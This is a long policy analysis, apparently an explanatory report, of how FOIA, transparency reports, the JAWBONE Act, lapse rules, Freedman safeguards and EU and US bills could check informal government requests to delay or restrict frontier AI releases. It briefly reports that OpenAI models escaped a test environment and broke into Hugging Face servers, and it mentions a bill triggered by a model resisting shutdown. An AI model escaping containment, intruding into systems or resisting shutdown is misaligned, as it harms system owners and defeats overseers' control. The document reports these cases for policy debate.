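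**Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. Officials wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That phrase matches neither American standard exactly, because the top-secret label is for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" and the secret label is for "serious damage". Protect Democracy took an official's remark in August about unclassified documents as an admission that the framework was not classified, and did not ask for the classified thresholds. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the document later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request. Judges usually defer to the government about classification, but they can read the documents in private to check.

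**Exemption 3** covers information that other statutes keep secret. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with officials. That description fits a report of a software flaw much better than a seven-page policy or a list of approved customers.

**Exemption 4** protects confidential business information obtained from a company. A customer list is a standard example. Secrecy also has a security purpose here, because publishing the names of organisations that hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would show thieves where to look for it. Officials told Protect Democracy that they could not reasonably separate anything for release, but they could black out the names and still release the date of each message, the office that sent it and whether officials were approving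 the list or only acknowledging it.

**Exemption 5** protects internal deliberation and legal advice. In a 2001 case about water rights and the Klamath Tribes, the Supreme Court held that documents exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests do not count as internal. The exemption therefore might not cover drafts that officials sent to three developers for comment. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the State Department to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that agencies were already following, although the government claimed the directive was a privileged presidential communication. The government has claimed the same privilege in the current case. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the October claims by early November.

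An informal request sent by email would be easier to obtain than the framework. Exemption 5 should not cover it, because officials would have sent it to an outside company. The officials' own words did not come from the company, so Exemption 4 should protect only details such as a customer's name or an unreleased feature. Unless the email was classified or another statute protected it, the agency should have to release most of it.

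But FOIA covers only records that exist, and it does not require anyone to take notes of a phone call. Courts have also held that it does not cover the President's closest advisers. The cyber director's office and the science office both responded to Protect Democracy's FOIA requests, which suggests they accept that the law applies to them. FOIA might not cover records of a request to a developer from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, although two of the force's leaders also hold posts at the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon, which FOIA does cover.

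FOIA is also too slow to help anyone affected by a short delay. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog in fiscal 2025 after agencies received 1.7 million requests, up by a million from a decade earlier. The Department of Education averaged 171 days to complete a simple request. Protect Democracy sued and still waited 12 weeks for its refusal, much longer than the 13 days the GPT-5.6 preview lasted.

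#### Secrecy about methods and secrecy about process

The White House argues that parts of the testing must stay secret and that national-security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts this but argues that targeted restrictions would be enough. It adds that a secret review does not give the public an independent reason to believe a developer's safety claims, which is much of a review's purpose.

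Security details also become less sensitive with time. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report explaining why its safeguards had failed. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. Protect Democracy uses the case to argue that quick disclosure helps safety researchers. OpenAI chose what to publish about itself, so the case is an imperfect model for government disclosure. But it shows that a detailed account of a serious security failure can appear within about six weeks, which makes it harder to justify keeping a completed request secret indefinitely.

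### What companies report

A developer always knows when officials have approached it, so it could tell the public without waiting for a FOIA response. Internet companies have published transparency reports on government demands since Google began doing so in 2010. Each company records the demands it receives for user data or content removal and publishes only the totals, usually every six months. Secrecy orders can delay even the totals, and American law lets companies publish only broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, for national-security demands.

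These reports work much better for demands that arrive with legal papers than for informal requests, as a British case showed in 2022. London's Metropolitan Police had asked Meta to review a drill music clip, and Meta removed it under its own rules. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the police for figures under freedom-of-information law. In one year, the force had asked social media and streaming companies to review music content 286 times, and 255 of those requests had led to removals. Meta's reports did not provide these figures, but the public could get them from the police, who had kept count. The Board recommended that Meta start publishing data on requests of this kind.

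OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government demands for user data, but no AI developer is known to publish a regular count of informal requests about its models. Nothing requires developers to do so. The public heard about the review of OpenAI's Astra only because Altman mentioned it.

A court order can forbid a company to reveal a demand for user data, but an informal request comes with no such order. A developer may still keep a request secret because it has signed a nondisclosure agreement, which the executive order allows for, or because it wants to stay on good terms with officials. Developers would also disclose selectively. OpenAI disclosed a request it disliked, but a developer has little reason to publicise one that delays a rival or gives its own customers early access.

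Publishing only totals would protect sensitive details, but it would give the public little information about requests to AI developers. The police figures were informative because there were hundreds of requests. OpenAI might receive two or three requests a year to hold back a model, and readers could not tell from a range of 0 to 499 whether it had received any. An exact count would show that requests happened, but not whether officials had asked for a day's delay or a ban on foreign customers.

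Developers already publish a safety document with each major model, and they could add a short entry stating which government had asked for a delay or a limit, when, and whether the company agreed. Because the document appears at release, most of the security reason for a delay would have passed by then. The entry would not cover a model that officials persuaded a company never to release.

Customers who lose access need to know sooner. The developer knows who they are and could tell each one that a government request was the reason. A customer told only of a "business decision" would not know that officials had been involved, and so would not know to complain to the government.

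### The JAWBONE Act's log

The *JAWBONE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require the government itself to keep the record. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2026 as S. 4749. Neither chamber is known to have voted on it by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be introduced again. The bill would also let people sue over coercion, but its logging rules would apply whether or not an official threatened anyone.

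#### What officials would have to record

The log is for "covered communications", which are messages that a federal officer or employee, acting in an official role, sends to a broadcaster, an online service or a provider of an AI system. The messages must concern either something the provider does or does not do "with respect to actual or potential expression" on or from its service, or the provider's policies for publishing or moderating expression.

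The record includes the contents and what the bill calls metadata (the date and the names, employers and contact details of the sender and recipient). It does not cover the company's replies, so it would show what officials asked for but not whether the developer agreed.

The definition of a communication includes oral ones, so agencies would have to log phone calls as well as emails. This partly answers the objection that a log would lead officials to make requests by phone instead. But agencies would find these calls through "reasonable efforts, including employee self-reporting", and the logging provisions set no penalty for an official who leaves one out. An official who wanted to hide a request could choose not to report the call.

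If developers also had to record the requests they received, an inspector could compare the two lists and catch omissions more easily. The bill does not require developers to keep such a record.

#### The steps from call to website

NIST would have a year to write standards for the log, covering how agencies label each communication, what metadata they collect, which formats and security measures they use, and how they check their own records. NIST could adapt the standards to each agency's needs and would review them at least every two years.

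The director of the White House science office would then require agencies to adopt the standards and would run a central portal. At least once every 120 days, each agency would send the portal any covered communications it had not yet reported. The director would publish a description of each communication on a searchable public website, summarising its contents and identifying every express or implied request for a "content action". For an AI system, a content action means adding, changing or removing information the system provides, or limiting a person's interaction with the system.

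The bill sets no deadline for opening the portal or for publishing descriptions once they arrive. If the log had been running in 2026, the GPT-5.6 request would have had to reach the portal by about 22 October, roughly 15 weeks after the public launch. The log therefore could not have helped customers who were waiting for the model. But the delay largely answers the objection that notice exposes a vulnerability, because the developer would normally have had time to fix it.

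Under the bill, the science office would decide what to black out from the description of its own request, in consultation with the budget office and the agency concerned. It is one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, would audit each agency's logging every two years, including whether it had wrongly left communications out. The audits would not cover the White House offices that made the 2026 requests, because those offices have no inspector general.

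#### Whether a security delay would be logged

Federal officials would clearly have to log a request that a developer change what its chatbot tells users about a politician. It is less clear whether they would have to log a request to delay a launch for security reasons.

The bill defines expression as speech, text, images, video "or any other information" distributed by an AI system, among others. An unreleased model's future answers to the public are therefore potential expression, and a request to hold the model back concerns an omission that affects those answers. The definition contains no test of motive, so it would not matter that officials were worried about cyberattacks rather than opinions.

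An agency could reply that the bill's findings are about censorship and that the definition's examples concern publishing and moderating content. On that view, an official who asks for two more weeks of testing is concerned with a product's safety, not its expression. The argument is serious because judges often interpret a broad phrase in light of the words around it.

The literal reading is still stronger. The bill's ban on coercion uses the word "information" and limits it to lawful speech that the First Amendment protects. The logging section uses "expression" without that limit, which suggests that the drafters wanted the log to cover more than the ban does. But officials would make the first decision about what to log, and those who saw their request as a security matter would probably leave it out. NIST could prevent this by naming launch delays in its standards.

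The table applies the definition to federal requests like those of 2026.

| Request | Would the definition cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change a chatbot's answers on a political question | Yes | It directly concerns what the system tells users |
| Limit a preview to chosen customers | Probably | It limits who can interact with the system, which the bill treats as a content action |
| Delay a launch for security testing | Yes on the wording, but officials could dispute it | It holds back potential answers |
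| Share test results or provide a model for testing | Probably not | It gives officials information but does not change what the public receives |
| Allow "all lawful uses" in a military contract | Probably not | The bill exempts directions about an agency's own official use of a system |

The log would not cover requests from state officials, so it would have left out the Missouri attorney general's letters about chatbots and Donald Trump.

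#### What the exceptions leave out

The bill excludes communications about child sexual abuse material, and actions or threats that a warrant authorises. It also excludes actions taken under a lawful investigation or to enforce federal or state law, provided they do not violate the First Amendment. Officials could leave out a formal export-control order like the one on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They might also argue that the calls before such an order were part of enforcement, even though the public most needs to know about informal requests backed by a possible order.

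The definition also excludes the classified parts of a communication, but not the rest. An official cannot lawfully reveal secrets to developer staff who have no security clearance, so most of an ordinary phone call would still belong in the log. Officials could leave more out of the log if they made the request in a classified meeting.

The science office could black out any remaining text that a FOIA exemption protects, but it would have to mark which exemption it was using and restore the text once the exemption no longer applied. Officials used the same exemptions to withhold all 30 records in October, so an entry about a frontier model might be mostly blank. The entry would still show that a request had been made, which a person using FOIA now has to guess.

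The chairs and most senior minority members of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee would see the full record at least once a year. This confidential notice lets someone outside the executive branch check a request without publishing a vulnerability, and the minority members have a political reason to object. But the record excludes classified material, so these legislators would not see it. A classified annex for the intelligence committees, like the one the five senators suggested in August, would cover that material. Annual access is also slow, and Congress could instead require notice within a few days when officials ask a developer to delay or limit a release.

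## Ways to object to a request or appeal it

A public log would show people what officials had asked for, but nobody could use it to overturn a request. At present a developer can complain to the officials, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in public, or go to court, where problems of proof and timing make such cases hard to win. Lawmakers could add four more ways to challenge a request, which differ mainly in who decides.

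| Design | Who may use it | Who decides | How fast | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objection to the agency** | The developer | The agency that made the request | Days | The agency judges its own request |
| **Independent review** | The developer, and others if the rules allow it | An inspector general or a security-cleared panel | One or two weeks | A President can abolish a panel that no statute protects |
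| **Right to sue** | Anyone the request harmed | A federal judge | Weeks to years | Most delays end before a ruling |
| **Lapse** | Nobody has to file anything | Officials, who must issue a formal order or let the request end | A fixed date | Officials may have no suitable formal power, or may use a harsher one |

### Asking the agency to reconsider

Filing an objection with the agency is the quickest remedy and the best way to correct factual mistakes. Anthropic's tests indicated that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If the company could have filed those results and demanded an answer, officials would have had to dispute them or explain that they were worried about something else. One official did give such an explanation, but to Axios rather than in answer to an objection.

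The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would create this kind of procedure for formal orders. A developer that received an emergency order would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The deadline would prevent officials from putting off an answer indefinitely, but a developer refused by silence would get no reasons.

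The obvious weakness of reconsideration is that officials would be judging their own decision, as they do under Article 36-2 of Japan's Act. They may also deny that there is anything to reconsider. A White House official said in July that OpenAI had never needed permission to launch GPT-5.6. The same answer in writing in June would have given OpenAI most of what it could hope to win from an appeal.

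### An independent reviewer

Among American proposals, the U.S. Senate's JAWBONE Act comes closest to independent review. It would let a developer complain through the public log's website that an official had coerced it. The White House science office would have to forward a valid complaint within 15 days to the inspector general of the official's agency and to four senior members of the congressional commerce committees.

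This process would be too slow and too weak to help with a short delay. The science office, one of the two offices that approached OpenAI, could take longer to forward the complaint than the GPT-5.6 preview lasted. Neither the inspector general nor the legislators would have to rule on the complaint, and the request would stay in place while they investigated. A complaint about the White House offices, which have no inspector general, would reach only the legislators.

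A security-cleared panel could do better, and the United States already has one for a different purpose. In 2022 the government set up the Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. Its judges come from outside the government and hold security clearances. A cleared advocate argues for the complainant's interests, and the court's rulings bind the intelligence agencies. The process is not very open, however, because complainants never learn whether they were under surveillance.

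A panel that reviews AI requests would need engineers as well as lawyers. It could examine evidence that officials cannot show a company and check a model against the classified threshold for covered frontier models. The secrecy of that threshold raises concerns about accountability, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

A panel could require officials to withdraw a request in writing and tell other agencies that the developer was free to go ahead. Telling the other agencies would matter to a developer that feared punishment from one of them. The panel could not cancel the request as a court cancels an order, because a request is not binding. An executive order could create the panel quickly, but a later one could abolish it, so a statute would protect it better.

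### The JAWBONE Act's right to sue

The JAWBONE Act would also ban federal agencies and officials from coercing, or attempting to coerce, an AI provider in the United States into taking a "content action". Because the ban would cover attempts, a developer that refused a request could still sue over the threat.

Under the bill, any "person aggrieved" could sue, and a state's attorney general could sue on behalf of its residents. Those who won could recover their losses and legal costs and get a court order, but could not get punitive damages. Today, a developer can hardly ever recover money for an unlawful federal request. The bill also takes its definition of "agency" from a records law that expressly includes the Executive Office of the President, which would make it harder for White House offices to argue that they are not agencies.

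The bill defines coercion broadly. It covers harming a company, threatening to harm it, and implying the possibility. Judges would weigh eight factors. Three resemble the factors that courts already use, namely the official's tone, regulatory power and references to consequences. The other five are whether the message:

- was private or public
- included a disclaimer that it had no legal force
- gave facts that could help the recipient decide
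- was meant to help the recipient comply with existing law
- led the recipient to act against its own policies

The last factor could have helped OpenAI. The Center for American Progress reports that on the day the preview began, Sam Altman posted that GPT-5.6 was launching in limited form "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". His post is strong public evidence that the request changed what the company did, although a launch plan is not quite a policy.

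If a plaintiff lacked such evidence and the government asked the judge to dismiss the case, the judge could allow a search for evidence lasting up to 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. This would most help a customer left out of a preview, because the proof would be in messages between officials and the developer. But the search alone could take longer than the restriction lasts.

#### Whether a delayed launch is a "content action"

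The bill's definition of a content action, which the log also uses, includes limiting a user's interaction with an AI system, but only if the user is an "information content provider". That term comes from Section 230, the 1996 law on liability for online content, and covers anyone who helps create information available online. A business that wanted to write its website with GPT-5.6 would qualify, but a hospital that wanted to use the model to search its own network for flaws might not.

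A request to limit a preview keeps some of these users away from the model, so it probably counts. A request to delay the whole launch is a harder case. Under a literal reading it counts too, because it limits everyone's interaction with the system. The government could reply that officials cannot limit people's use of a product that nobody offers yet. It could add that the matching provision for online services gives suspending a user as its example, which suggests the drafters were thinking of services already in use.

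The rest of the definition, on adding, changing or removing information, is less helpful to the developer because an unreleased model provides no information to the public. This part also covers only speech that the First Amendment protects, so the plaintiff would have to argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, which is unsettled. A judge could reasonably rule either way on whether the definition covers a full delay. Congress could settle this by amending the definition to include requests to delay or restrict a release.

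Officials would have to prove that the exception for lawful investigations and law enforcement applied. That exception covers only "an action", whereas the one for warrants covers "an action or threat to take action". A court might therefore exempt an official who imposes export controls but not one who privately threatens to impose them. That would discourage hints, but it would also give officials a reason to issue the order without talking to the developer first.

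### Requests that lapse

Under a lapse rule, a request would end on a fixed date unless officials replaced it with a formal order. De Mooy's proposal to let a release go ahead when a review period ends uses the same idea. The developer would not have to complain about anyone, and officials could not extend a request by saying nothing.

Even after a nonbinding request expires, a nervous company might keep delaying its launch unless the expiry has some formal effect. Officials could be required to confirm in writing that the request has ended, and the law could bar agencies from punishing the developer for a later launch.

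Officials could also get around the rule by repeating a request. Lawmakers could copy a safeguard from the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on dangerous AI models. The bill would bar the Commerce Secretary from issuing a second temporary order on substantially the same conduct unless the facts were materially different.

#### The Freedman safeguards

The best-known American precedent for a lapse rule is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved the film, but it convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure unfairly burdened cinema owners who wanted to contest a ban. They had to start the court case, could not show the film while it continued, and had no assurance of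 a quick ruling. In an earlier Maryland case, the first court decision had taken four months and the final one six.

The Court required three safeguards:

- **Burden on the government.** The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- **Prompt decision.** Within a short, fixed period the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any ban before the court rules must be as brief as possible.
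- **Quick court review.** The procedure must assure a prompt final ruling by a judge.

In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Court set specific deadlines under this standard. It interpreted a customs law to require the government to start a court case within 14 days of a seizure and the trial court to decide it within 60 days of filing.

As far as outsiders know, the GPT-5.6 request had none of the three safeguards. Officials announced no end date, did not have to prove a danger, and never had to go before a judge. In *Bantam Books*, the case about the book distributor, the Court criticised a state commission for giving publishers no notice, hearing or court review, which supports applying similar standards to informal pressure.

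#### Proposals to apply them to AI models

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model could survive a First Amendment challenge if the system had the *Freedman* safeguards and clear standards for approval or refusal. They accept that the Constitution might not require the safeguards. Courts have not required them for content-neutral permit schemes that regulate the time, place and manner of speech, such as permits for events in a park.

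Others doubt that the First Amendment applies. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the reasoning of the DVD case to model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and concludes that limits on sharing them are lawful. By contrast, *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, calls the June export controls a licensing system for expression.

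In 1999 an appeals court panel applied the *Freedman* test for film censorship to a national-security control on software. It struck down export licensing for the source code of an encryption program, partly because the rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the judges could decide again. The ruling is therefore not binding.

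Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. The same approach makes practical sense for informal requests. Deadlines and a burden of proof protect developers from arbitrary delay, and Congress can require them without deciding what a model expresses. Security officials would find the burden of proof hardest to accept, because much of their evidence is secret. A judge or cleared reviewer could examine that evidence in private, as judges already do in disputes over classified records.

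### Formal powers that come with a procedure

#### The European Union

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 91 of the Act covers demands for information, Article 92 evaluations of models, Article 93 corrective measures and Article 101 fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

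Before using the first three powers, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, a term the Act does not define. This is the European counterpart of an informal request. An official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. If, during a dialogue about corrective measures, a developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding through a formal decision. Anthropic also made commitments while the Commerce Department's controls were in force in June, but no comparable decision recorded what it had agreed to or for how long.

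The office first used its formal information powers on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined its informal talks. These companies learned that staying silent could lead to a formal demand, which must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. An American developer that ignores an informal request has to guess what will follow.

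The Act also uses the word "request" for mandatory measures. Under Article 93 the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. Article 94 gives the developer rights of defence by applying the EU's general product-safety procedure, which normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond before a decision. In an urgent case the Commission can decide first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The Commission must tell the company the exact grounds for the decision and how to challenge it, and the company can ask the EU's courts to annul it.

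Developers facing fines have further protections. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, a developer may respond to preliminary findings in writing by a deadline the Commission sets. The regulation also covers access to the file and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 10 August, so there is little experience of how well these rights work.

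None of this guarantees public notice. In August the Commission did not name the companies that received its questions about safety and security, although they reportedly included some of the most advanced developers.

#### The American bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from listed causes such as a cyberattack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still before House committees.

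The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Officials would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. If there was no time, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The developer would have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to rule on the application. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order and disclose all the information behind it. A final order would need written findings, would last 90 days and would require new findings for each renewal. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

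This is far more procedure than Anthropic had in June, and an order under the bill would also have to state the criteria for ending it. Court review is the weak point. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer, and no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a judge might never rule on whether the facts had justified it. The entire 18-day ban on Fable 5 would have fit within the period of a provisional order.

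The bill could also limit informal requests. Its emergency procedure would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could act with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A request that in practice makes a company hold back its model arguably has that effect. A developer could sue over any such action taken outside that procedure, and the court would have to set a schedule within ten days.

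Officials could avoid the clause by giving a less dramatic reason. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause concerns restrictions on "imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". If officials asked for a delay because they wanted more time to test a model's safeguards, the developer would have to prove that their real reason was an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also make an improper action "unenforceable", but this would have little effect on a request that officials never had the power to enforce.

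The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a model resisting a shutdown or causing at least ten deaths through unintended conduct. Problems found in structured testing would not count, so the bill would not have authorised the request over GPT-5.6, which was still unreleased. The developer could ask a federal appeals court to review an order within 60 days. It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers had no right to such notice in June.

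Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before halting a model. The risk threshold resembles the FRONTIER Act's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and no other federal agency or officer could suspend a model. Of the three American proposals, this one is closest to *Freedman*, because the government would have to start the case and prove the danger. It is also the most favourable to developers, and Anthropic had just lost two products to an order that no judge approved. LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill's ban on suspensions by other agencies would probably not cover an informal request to hold a model back.

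The Center for American Progress wants every restriction on a model to be disclosed and open to court review, whatever legal power officials use, and suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. An override would give legislators more influence than receiving a copy of the order does, but Congress rarely acts within two weeks.

### A timetable for GPT-5.6

The dates of the GPT-5.6 request show how much an appeal could achieve. Suppose officials had to put the request in writing on day 0, OpenAI could object until day 3, an independent reviewer had to rule by day 10, and the request lapsed on day 30. Day 0 in the table is 24 June, the date of the first public evidence of the request, although officials may have asked earlier.

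| Day | Date in 2026 | Step in the procedure | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 June | Officials deliver the written request | Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and told staff about the request |
| 2 | 26 June | None | The limited preview began |
| 3 | 27 June | Last day to object | The preview continued |
| 10 | 4 July | Reviewer's deadline | The preview continued |
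| 14 | 8 July | None | Axios reported the administration's go-ahead |
| 15 | 9 July | None | OpenAI launched the model to the public |
| 30 | 24 July | The request lapses unless officials issue an order | The model had been public for 15 days |

At best, a ruling on 4 July would have let OpenAI launch five days earlier than it did. Even that is optimistic, because CAISI tested the model during the preview, and a reviewer without CAISI's full results would probably have hesitated to overrule security officials. The lapse date would have made no difference.

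The reviewer could have saved more time by first ruling, on day 5 (29 June), only on whether the limits should continue during the review, much as judges issue temporary orders. A ruling for OpenAI would have allowed a launch ten days earlier, but the reviewer would have had less evidence and been more likely to allow a dangerous release.

The written request on day 0 could have made more difference than the appeal. If it had stated that OpenAI was free to launch, as the White House later maintained, the company could have launched on 26 June without appealing. A reviewer's ruling would also have set a precedent for the next developer, even if OpenAI had lost.

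The lapse rule is more useful against requests with no clear end, such as officials' objection to wider access to Mythos, which they had made by 29 April. Under a 30-day rule, the objection would have lapsed by 29 May unless officials had issued an order. The administration approved a longer access list at about that time, so the rule might not have widened access any sooner, but Anthropic would have known when it could stop asking for approval.

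### What procedure could make worse

A request with a deadline and an appeal may look more like an order than a phone call does. A developer that ignored it would be defying a recorded government position, and officials who had to either issue an order or let the request lapse on day 30 might issue the order. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that an order could be much worse for customers than a limited preview.

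Lawmakers could reduce the risk with two rules. The first would require officials to state in every request that it has no legal force and that refusing it carries no penalty. The JAWBONE Act would encourage the statement about legal force by making it relevant to whether officials had coerced the company. The second would apply the procedure only to requests to delay, limit or withdraw a model. Officials could then warn a company that criminals had found a way past a model's safeguards without triggering a deadline or appeal, so the procedure would give them no reason to hesitate.

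Some officials would still switch to vaguer hints to avoid the paperwork, and no procedure can fully prevent that. But a company that received only a hint could ask for a written request and treat a refusal as evidence that officials were not asking for anything.

A developer may also fear that an appeal will anger officials. Even a small risk of retaliation could deter an appeal, as the invented figures used earlier to explain compliance show. A limited preview cost the imaginary developer $5 million a day, so winning an appeal that let it launch five days sooner would be worth $25 million. With an even chance of winning, the appeal is worth $12.5 million on average. A forced withdrawal would cost $760 million, so the developer would do better not to appeal if appealing raised the chance of withdrawal by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

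The JAWBONE Act would let companies complain "without retaliation by the Federal Government", but it sets no specific penalty for retaliation. Automatic review would protect developers better. A rule could require officials to send every covered request to the reviewer, who would examine it whether or not the developer objected. Officials then could not infer the company's attitude from a review. Companies in Japan often do not use their procedural rights, which also supports making review automatic.

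Automatic review would not by itself give excluded users a chance to be heard. Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, only the developer has an express right to a hearing or reconsideration.

The JAWBONE Act is broader because any aggrieved person could sue, including a customer that lost access. European rules offer a cheaper route. 高 explains that Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation within its remit. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that companies that build products on another developer's model have a separate channel. Both routes concern violations by companies, so they would not help a customer who thought officials had asked for too much.

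An American reviewer could accept short written submissions from users without giving all of them a right to appeal. Organisations that officials had removed from a customer list, or refused to add to one, would have the strongest claim to a full hearing, because the decision was about them in particular. The telecoms company that lost access to Mythos over suspected ties to China could have answered the suspicion at such a hearing, even if officials kept their sources secret.
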